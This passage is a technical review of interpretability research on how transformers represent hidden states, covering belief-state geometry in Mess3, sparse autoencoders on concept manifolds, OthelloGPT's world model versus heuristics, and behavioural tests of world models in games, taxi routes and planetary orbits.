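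Mess3 has infinitely many reachable beliefs. Each of its three tokens maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Sequences of two tokens give nine copies, sequences of three give 27, and the reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

A network that predicts well should represent these points differently even when they imply the same probabilities for the next token. In the zero-one-random process, an observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen 0 then 1 both consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, but only the second knows that the token after that will be a 0.

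### Finding the pattern by regression

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences. They calculated the correct belief $b$ for every input, recorded the activation $a$ after the last layer, and fitted a linear map:

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

This is a linear probe that predicts numbers instead of classes. When they plotted its predictions in the triangle, the fractal appeared.

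A map from 64 dimensions to a triangle is flexible, so the researchers checked whether it could have produced the fractal by itself. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the target shape but breaks its link to the activations, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs predicted the other 80% about as accurately as a map fitted to all of them. The error also fell steadily as the transformer trained.

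A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 reachable beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector. Distances between the true beliefs then explained 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered points, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions.

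The last layer only has to produce the next token, so it can drop distinctions that matter for later tokens. A probe's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information. But concatenating activations from all the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes it more important to test on held-out data. Shai and colleagues describe that test only for Mess3.

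They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear pattern, though training tends to produce it. None of these tests changed an activation, so they show that the beliefs can be read from the network but not whether the network uses them.

### Untrained networks can look as if they track states

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) examines how much of this kind of structure comes from training. X trained two-layer transformers on a process with four hidden states and six tokens, varying how clearly the tokens reveal the state. X then sorted the activations into four groups of nearby points, matched the groups to the hidden states, and estimated transition probabilities by counting how often one group followed another. The table shows the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the estimated and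 true probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match.

| How well tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

Training makes a clear difference only in the second row. In the first row, the trained network does clearly better than random groups, but an untrained network does almost as well.

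Linear probes for the belief state had the same problem. They explained 78% to 93% of the variance in the trained networks, which was at most marginally better than in untrained ones. A probe on the last four tokens did at least as well as either. The last few tokens nearly determine the belief in this process, and even a network with random weights retains information about recent tokens. X also trained an SAE on the activations, but this did not improve the recovered transitions in any of the three conditions.

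Interventions gave better evidence. X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured the change in output. Replacements from a different group changed the output more than replacements from the same group. The difference was 0.227 when tokens revealed the state well, 0.072 in the middle condition and 0.002 when they revealed it poorly. In the last condition, an ideal observer is never very sure of the state, so a smooth range of beliefs may describe the activations better than four separate groups.

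### How attention builds the shape

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a sum can achieve:

$$r_d = \Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

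Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each token adds the correction it would justify if it were the only token seen.

In Mess3 a correction shrinks by a factor of $1 - 3x$ at every step, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each other state. With $x = 0.05$ the factor is 0.85. For the sequence A, B, the calculation is:

| | State A | State B | State C |
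|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correction for B | −0.26 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Correction for A, one step earlier | 0.44 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 0.51 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Correct belief | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The sum ranks the states correctly but gives one a negative probability, which puts the point outside the triangle. Something after the attention head has to bend the shape so that it fits inside the triangle.

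Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in one-layer transformers. The activations formed a fractal that matched the formula after attention, then the correct pattern of beliefs after the MLP. The attention weights decayed with distance at the predicted rate, almost regardless of which tokens were present. The vectors that the head added for the three tokens pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The match was closest when a state emitted its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, so the formula should fit less well in the worked example, where this probability is 0.85.

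The theory also predicts that one head is not enough when $x$ is above 1/3. The factor $1 - 3x$ is then negative, so a token's correction changes sign at every step. A single head cannot reproduce this because attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head formed an incomplete pattern and predicted worse than those with two, which handled the sign changes by adding vectors in opposite directions.

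This is stronger evidence than a regression alone, because the theory predicts details of the attention pattern that nobody fitted a probe to find. Piotrowski and colleagues give a less complete account of the MLP, describing how it stretches and compresses the shape but not deriving the calculation.

### Data from several sources

Real training data comes from many sources, and a predictor has to infer which one produced the sequence it is reading. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) studied the simplest case in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, an article from the research group Simplex. They trained a four-layer transformer on two Mess3 processes with different settings. Each sequence came entirely from one process, and both processes used the same three tokens, so no single token identified the source.

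The correct belief now covers six hidden states and has two parts:

$$\eta = (w_1 b_1,\; w_2 b_2)$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probabilities of the two sources, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the beliefs an observer would hold if they knew the source. Suppose the first source has probability 0.9 and $b_1$ is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Then the first part, $w_1 b_1$, is (0.765, 0.0675, 0.0675), and the entries of the second part, $w_2 b_2$, add up to 0.1. As the evidence for one source grows, its triangle grows and the other shrinks towards a point. The triangles of all sizes form a cone when stacked together.

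Regression on the transformer's activations recovered both cones and explained about 98.5% of the variance on new sequences, compared with about 45% for an untrained network. Training matters more here than in X's first condition, perhaps because a network can identify the source only from how tokens follow one another over a longer stretch. The cones were cleanest when Ray and colleagues started training from small weights.

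The shrinking may also help explain a result from Othello. In the network trained on a mixture of standard Othello and DelFlank, probes could barely read the DelFlank board on sequences that almost certainly came from standard Othello. If the network scales its representation of each board by the probability of that board's game, the DelFlank representation would be very small on those sequences and hard for probes to read.

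Sources can also run at the same time. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the token showed that it had five parts. Each process has three hidden dimensions, so a joint belief about all five varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only 10, two for each process.

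After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues varied one process at a time and counted the dimensions that responded. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, compared with 12 for all five together, so the five subspaces hardly overlapped. A network 480 dimensions wide, which had ample room for the joint belief, gave similar results.

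Keeping a separate belief about each of the five processes loses no information as long as the tokens never make the processes' states depend on one another. Replacing some tokens with random ones breaks this condition. Networks trained on this noisy data still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better.

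The result suggests an answer to a problem that the 2024 work raised for board games. A simplex with one corner for every possible Othello board would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, but separate beliefs about each square fit in the 128 dimensions calculated earlier. Keeping the beliefs separate loses no information, because an ideal observer who has seen the moves is certain of every square.

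### What an SAE does with a triangle

Within one triangle of beliefs, every point is a mixture of the same few states. Ray and colleagues therefore expect "sparse dense subspaces", in which only a few sources matter at once, but each of those uses all its dimensions. An SAE instead assumes sparsity among single directions.

Suppose an SAE has three latents whose directions run from the centre of the triangle to its corners, 120° apart. It could represent the belief (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) by using those three probabilities as the latent values. But the directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.05 from each value gives the same point with a sparser set of values, (0.31, 0.54, 0). Any belief can be represented this way with at most two active latents, but their values are no longer the probabilities, and each latent is off whenever its state is the least probable.

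If only one latent may be active, three directions are far too few. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the one nearest to a point is at most $180°/n$ away, so a single latent misses at most $\sin^2(180°/n)$ of the point's squared distance from the centre.

| Directions | Largest angle to the nearest | Largest share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 75% |
| 6 | 30° | 25% |
| 12 | 15° | 7% |
| 24 | 7.5° | 2% |

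A wide dictionary with few active latents will therefore tend to divide the triangle into wedges, with one latent covering each. The borders between wedges are arbitrary, and another training run may put them elsewhere. When an SAE splits a discrete feature, by contrast, the parts may correspond to real differences, such as lowercase and uppercase letters.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole shape, as the three corner latents do. In shattering, each latent covers its own piece of the shape. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group covers the whole shape.

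The researchers tested this on artificial activations that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs shattered the shapes when very few latents were active, were best at capturing them compactly with about four, and diluted them with more. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the SAEs mostly diluted the shapes. Among the latents that responded to years, some were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others responded to the decade.

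An accurate description of one such latent can still miss the shape. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one temperature latent is described as cold weather and another as extreme heat, but neither description includes the scale that connects them.

To recover the shape, a researcher has to find out which latents belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, since latents that span a shape may be at right angles. Patterns of activity are more useful. The study fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

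$$\ln p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is +1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active, so $J_{ij}$ measures the remaining link between two latents. It is positive if they tend to be active together, as in compact capture, and negative if they tend not to be, as in shattering. Strong links of either sign put latents in the same group. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, these links separated the three groups well, while cosine similarity did not.

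### A pipeline for finding belief shapes

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looks specifically for simplexes. The method has five steps.

1. Cluster the dictionary directions so that those in each cluster lie close to one low-dimensional subspace. Unlike a search for similar directions, this can group directions at right angles.
2. Set all latents outside a cluster to zero and decode the rest, which gives the cluster's own contribution to each activation.
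3. Fit a simplex to these points with AANet, an autoencoder that describes every point as a weighted mixture of a few corners. Try different numbers of corners and stop where adding more no longer helps much.
4. Sort the latents at random into null clusters of the same sizes and put them through the same steps.
5. Check whether the mixture weights predict the next token better than the cluster's best single latent does.

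The last step is included because latents that merely tile a region can also look like a simplex. Levinson reasons that with tiling, one latent would already carry all the useful information.

Levinson first tried the clustering and fitting on a small transformer for which the right answer was known. The data again combined five independent processes into 432 tokens. The network's top prediction was right 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. In the best setting, the method produced six clusters. Five each matched a different process, and the sixth was noise. Linear regression from the clusters explained 31% to 89% of the variance in the correct beliefs, and 61% on average.

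This is a partial success, because the average comes from the best of many settings, and choosing the setting this way requires knowing the answer. Levinson also reports no comparison with an untrained network, though X's results show that this comparison is important.

Levinson also concludes that the five processes share directions, whereas Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found nearly separate subspaces. Levinson's evidence is that several processes are visible in the same principal components, the directions of greatest variance. But those components can mix two perpendicular subspaces that have similar variance, so the two findings may not conflict.

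On the language model Gemma-2-9B, 13 clusters and three null clusters passed the geometric screening. The mixture weights beat the best single latent in five of the 13 clusters, for points near the corners, points in the interior, or both. The results table shows this for none of the null clusters, although its caption mentions one. Steering towards a corner worked best for a cluster related to grammatical person, which scored 0.42, but one null cluster scored 0.36.

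Levinson calls this preliminary evidence, and the main test is weaker than it looks because three mixture weights that add up to 1 give the regression two free numbers, while a single latent gives it one. Two unrelated latents could also predict better than either alone, so a comparison with the best pair of latents would be fairer.

### Planting a hidden variable in ordinary text

Nobody has true labels for hidden variables such as style or grammatical role, and Levinson sees this as the main obstacle to confirming the Gemma result. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a variable to the text. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents and steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction followed a Markov chain on a ring, staying the same with probability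 0.95 and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours.

Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, on the text alone. An ideal observer who knows the chain and how each direction changes Gemma's predictions can calculate the correct belief about the active direction at every token. Linear regression from the student's activations explained 49% of the variance in that belief. The most probable direction in the regression's estimate was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

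Most of this does not depend on the ring. A control student reached 41% after training on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven. Both students could recognise the effects of each direction, but only the first could learn which changes were likely.

Separately from the shape of the beliefs, Jerpelea asked whether the eight states themselves lie on a ring. The average activations for the eight states formed a circle in the right order, but this could have been because an activation just after a change may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change in each document, the circle disappeared from the two main components.

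A direct search for a circle still found one, which explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages. That is only slightly better than the average of about 29% for a circle through eight points in an arbitrary order. But the true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders, while in the control students it ranked near the middle. The order therefore seems to come from the chain, though it is a minor part of how the student represents these states.

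Jerpelea did not edit the activations, so the study does not show that the student uses the ring or the beliefs. The student would be a good subject for Levinson's pipeline, because its text looks natural and the correct belief is known at every token.

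## Is a readable state a world model or a set of shortcuts?

A probe can read the board from OthelloGPT's activations, and editing the represented board changes the network's moves, but neither result shows how the network works out the board. It might apply the rules of Othello in a general form, or it might combine many local rules of thumb, each tied to particular squares and right most of the time. A network that relies on rules of thumb could represent the board almost perfectly in ordinary games and still go wrong in unusual positions, where several of them fail together.

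### A rule that ignores colour

Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that OthelloGPT is probably a "bag of heuristics" of this kind, though they could not rule out that it also learns one compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* repeats their main example, a neuron in layer 1 (these studies number the layers from 0 to 7). If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

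The rule is often right. A4 is on the edge of the board, and D4 is a centre square, which is never empty. If the new disc traps the discs on B4 and C4, they become the colour of the player who has just moved, so they are "theirs" for the next player. But the neuron doesn't check colours. Suppose Black plays A4 to trap a white disc on B5 against a black one on C6, while B4, C4, D4 and E4 are white and F4 is empty. The discs on B4, C4 and D4 don't flip, so they are still "mine" for White, yet the neuron pushes all three towards "theirs". Lin and colleagues found that the network then takes more layers to settle on the board state but eventually gets it right, because other rules outweigh the mistaken one.

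Even the check for occupied squares is indirect. A layer-0 neuron suppresses the layer-1 neuron unless B4 appears earlier in the game, and three attention heads supply that information. The rule also doesn't apply to other parts of the board, unlike a general rule for flipping discs.

### How much of the network do such rules explain?

Lin and colleagues also studied how the network computes legal moves from the board. A move is legal if at least one pattern on the board allows it. Each pattern for a move specifies a direction and a number of trapped discs, so a direction with $d$ squares beyond the move has $d-1$ possible patterns. The whole board has 1,036 patterns, including 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can play.

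Each of 610 neurons detected a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%, perhaps because the neurons there even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

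*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the state of each square, the latest move and the discs just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explain more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). Linear models and an older rule-learning algorithm did worse. When the researchers replaced these neurons with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

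The researchers ran a finer test of whether the neurons for a pattern matter specifically for that pattern. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the move's probability in positions where only that pattern held, and again in positions where only the other did.

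| Effect on the move's probability | Move legal by the targeted pattern | Move legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Average drop, 48 outer squares | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

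The average drop was only about twice as large for the targeted pattern. The 5- to 10-fold stronger effect reported in the abstract describes the large drops in the last rows. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise it. The trees have a depth of four, so a single path can test at most four conditions. A move that traps three discs needs five (the empty square, the three discs and the disc at the far end).

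These late neurons are weak evidence for the heuristics objection, because any network that turns a board into legal moves has to detect such patterns somehow, and a neuron that does so is using the board. The A4 neuron is more relevant because it helps construct the board. But local rules may be only part of how the network does this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves and do not fit the first paper's rule-based account.

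### Two routes to the same board

Researchers can also test for a world model without looking inside the network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats a game as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states in which the current state and the next token determine the next state. A model recovers the automaton if, from every state, it can generate all the valid continuations and no others.

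Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can miss serious failures. In one version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full, even though the program has no information about the board. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that any two distinct states of a minimal automaton differ in some continuation, but the shortest continuation that distinguishes them may be many moves long.

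The first of their two tests, compression, checks whether a model treats two sequences alike if they lead to the same state. In the notation of the earlier Othello examples, which numbers the rows in the opposite direction from standard notation, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5. The openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 then give the same board with White to move, and White's only legal moves are C4 and E6. A model that accepts both moves after the first opening but rejects E6 after the second fails the test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues sample 30 continuations after one sequence and check that the model also gives every move in them a probability above 0.01 after the other. A single violation counts as a failure.

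The second test, distinction, checks whether the model separates sequences that lead to different states. After C5, C4, Black can play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. After C5, C6, Black can play C7, D6, E3 or F4. The shortest continuations that are legal only after the first opening are B3, C3, D3 and F3. Longer ones begin with E3, which is legal after both. Recall is the share of these distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first opening but not after the second. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

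### Random games and championship games

Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied both tests to the two original Othello networks.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network's score of zero on the compression test probably exaggerates its failure. The network learned to predict strong players' moves, so it may give a legal but poor move a probability below 0.01. The order of moves may also reveal something about the players, so a network that tracks the board perfectly could make different predictions for the same position and fail the test.

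A second experiment avoids this problem because it measures only legality. As each network generated games, Vafa, Chen and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. With no replacements, both networks always produced legal games. When 1% of moves were replaced at random, only 66% of the championship network's games were legal. At that rate, about 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one replacement, so roughly three-quarters of the games with a replacement included an illegal move. At a 10% replacement rate, 5% of the championship network's games were legal, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

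One would expect a set of shortcuts to fail this way. But the championship network was also trained on far fewer games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of game. The replacement test is also easier for the other network, because its training data consists of random legal moves. Its success shows that it tracks the board throughout random play, but not that it would do so in positions that random play almost never reaches.

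Vafa, Chen and colleagues also trained larger transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. Their results are a clearer case of a readable state without consistent behaviour. A linear probe on a network trained on random routes identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy, but the network's compression score was only 0.50. The score was 1.00 when the test covered only one turn ahead.

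The test is strict, so a score of 0.50 may make the model look worse than it is. If each of the 30 continuations has 50 turns, a pair of sequences passes only if the model's predictions agree on all 1,500 turns. If disagreements were spread evenly, one in about 2,200 turns would fail half of the pairs. The network trained on random routes also handled detours well, completing 97% of trips when half of its turns were replaced at random, while networks trained on the shortest routes completed almost none.

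### From planetary orbits to gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reason that a network with a world model should rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

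The true force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to describe the fine-tuned network's predictions. The search gave a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. It found the correct law every time when applied to the predictions of a model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

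One Othello experiment gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network uses the board to generalise from these examples, it should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different answers to sequences that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board to generalise.

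Vafa, Chang and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When they fine-tuned Mamba, a sequence model that is not a transformer, to output the whole board, its boards were often wrong but still implied the right legal moves. Models of all five architectures they tested were also more likely to give the same output for two different boards if those boards allowed the same moves. They cite Lin's study in support of this interpretation.

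Their evidence against a board representation in OthelloGPT is limited. They trained their own networks, whose top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for OthelloGPT. The Othello test used only 210 ten-move openings, all leading to the same board. Fine-tuning also tests which features are easiest to reuse, and a network may use a board representation to choose moves even if another feature is easier to connect to a new label.

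Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits partly to how the data were encoded. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings of their published network with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. The network could hardly compute gravity without accurate distances.

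Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The figures are approximate $R^2$ values for linear probes.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler might have done, but given only two positions it seems to compute the force, as Isaac Newton would. Fitting an ellipse gave better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy does not necessarily favour the deeper law.

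The result for two positions is almost forced. If $r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $a_t$ the acceleration, then for a short interval $\Delta t$

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_t.$$

A network that predicts $r_{t+1}$ accurately from the two earlier positions must in effect calculate the acceleration. A probe could also recover the components of the force by combining the two known positions with the prediction. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not edit the force or the ellipse, so they did not show that the networks use either. They also used simpler orbits than the originals, with a single time interval and a sun of fixed mass.

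### Can activations reveal a broken rule?

In response to the championship result, Cao and colleagues asked whether OthelloGPT's activations reflect the rules as well as the board. They labeled the three kinds of illegal move R1 (the square is occupied), R2 (the square is empty, but the move traps no discs) and R3 (the move is legal only for the opponent).

Suppose the game opens with C5 and C4, and Black is to move. Playing C4 again breaks R1, and playing A1 breaks R2. Playing D6 breaks R3, because White could play there but Black cannot. R3 violations are strictly a subclass of R2 violations, since they also trap nothing for the player who makes the move.

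OthelloGPT mostly follows these rules when it generates its own games. Cao and colleagues sampled each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 of 1,000 games were legal throughout. Sampling is a harder test than always taking the top prediction, because even a tiny chance of an illegal move at each step can add up over 58 moves.

To train probes for legality, they took moves from 800 legal games and replaced each with illegal alternatives, leaving the earlier moves unchanged. They read the activation at the position of the substituted move. On new games, a linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe classified moves as "legal", R1, R2 or R3 with 78% accuracy, against 25% for guessing.

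R1 was the hardest class, with an F1 score of 0.64. This is surprising because a repeated token alone reveals most attempts to play on an occupied square. A possible reason is that training included no illegal moves, so the network did not need to record them. The probes may be detecting side effects of an impossible input rather than a feature that represents legality.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It uses the distance between successive activations, which they call the step length. If $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$, the detector computes

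$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step length at that move in legal games. A high $g_t$ means an unusually short step. The final score compares the four steps from move $t$ onwards with the four before it:

$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{after}} - \bar g_{\text{before}}\big)$$

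Here $\bar g_{\text{after}}$ is the average of $g$ over moves $t$ to $t+3$, and $\bar g_{\text{before}}$ is its average over moves $t-4$ to $t-1$.

If $g$ averages 0 before a move and 0.6 from that move onwards, the score is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.6 \approx 0.85$, which is above the threshold of 0.618 that Cao and colleagues chose for balanced accuracy.

On the raw activations, the detector's AUROC was 0.68 for illegal moves in general, 0.76 for R2 and 0.60 for R1. Step length did better than both activation length and the angle between successive steps in eight of the nine spaces compared. Measuring steps in the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) sometimes helped, and the best of the eight types, the Gated SAE, reached an AUROC of about 0.75.

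An illegal move produces a shorter step, perhaps because an R2 move flips no discs and so leaves the network less of its board to update than a legal move does. The detector would then be responding to how much the board changes, not to legality. Comparing R2 moves with legal moves that flip a single disc could test this.

The scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones. In games generated by OthelloGPT, about one move in 480 was illegal. If the same rates applied there, only about 0.4% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The detector also needs a set of games known to be legal and three further moves, and it does not identify which rule was broken.

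Some of the controls are good. The original game's remaining moves follow both the illegal move and the legal alternative it is compared with, so an awkward continuation alone can't explain the difference. When Cao and colleagues compared one legal alternative with another, the scores were close to chance. But they left causal tests to future work, so they did not test whether pushing the activations towards "illegal" changes the network's behaviour.

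Another of their experiments tests the rule for flipping discs more directly. They compared two legal moves from the same position, one that flips a particular disc and one that leaves it alone. Across 1,000 such pairs, the board probe's "mine" minus "theirs" score for that disc differed by 14 on average between the two moves, a very large gap. The network therefore updates its board much as the rule requires, though an average could hide rare positions in which several heuristics fail.

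### Can local rules add up to a world model?

OthelloGPT's architecture favors local rules. A person can update the board after each move, starting from the previous board. OthelloGPT takes several layers to compute the board at each move, and only later layers can read the finished board from an earlier move. Updating the board move by move would therefore need a new layer for every move, but a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. The network has to infer most of the flips in parallel, and a natural way to do that is to apply rough rules that later layers correct.

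An exact algorithm might also look like a collection of local rules inside a network. A program that checks for legal moves one direction at a time would become many local tests if a network ran all the checks at once. Finding many local rules therefore does not show that the network lacks a general method. It matters more whether the rules have the same form on every part of the board and whether they cover every case. The A4 rule does not carry over to other squares, and OthelloGPT still makes occasional illegal moves. Both suggest that its method is less regular than the rules of Othello.

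Training on random games helps a collection of such rules work as a whole. Random play reaches a much wider range of positions than expert play, so a rule that often fails when the model predicts legal moves raises the training loss, and training can add other rules to correct it. The high compression and distinction scores suggest that this happened.

When researchers edit OthelloGPT's internal board state to a position that no legal game can reach, the model usually predicts the legal moves for that position. Its later layers therefore do more than recall familiar games. But the edit bypasses the layers that work out the board from the moves, where the A4 neuron operates, so these experiments cannot show whether those layers would construct an unusual board correctly.

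### Different definitions of a world model

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it by what a simple function can read from the activations. They place no condition on how the network computes the state, and they allow a world model to exist alongside brittle heuristics. Chawla and colleagues also define a world model by what the network's activations represent. Under these definitions, the A4 neuron can be part of a world model.

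The studies by Vafa and others define it by behaviour, which gives different verdicts.

| Definition | Network trained on random games | Network trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| A simple function reads the state from the activations (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg) | Yes, for over 99% of squares | Less accurately, with at least 9.4% of squares wrong even for nonlinear probes |
| The model accepts exactly the valid continuations of every state (Vafa, Chen and colleagues) | Very nearly, in the positions tested | No |
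| The model generalises through the state when it learns a new task (Vafa, Chang and colleagues) | No, for a separately trained transformer | Not tested |

For Liu and colleagues, a world model should capture the mechanism that generates the data as well as predict accurately, so a network that fits ellipses to planetary orbits has not learned a Newtonian world model. Under the representational definition, the ellipse could itself be a world model if the network uses it to predict the planet's position.

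Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, sees some evidence of world models in transformers trained on narrow tasks such as Othello, but also evidence for bags of heuristics. Mitchell suggests asking which questions a particular world model should be able to answer. For OthelloGPT, a useful question would be whether it can still compute the board when many of its local rules give the wrong answer. Researchers could search for legal games in which neurons like the one for A4 misfire together, then compare the network's errors in these games with its errors in ordinary games of the same length. If the errors rose sharply, the network would have a readable board in most games but no reliable way of computing it.
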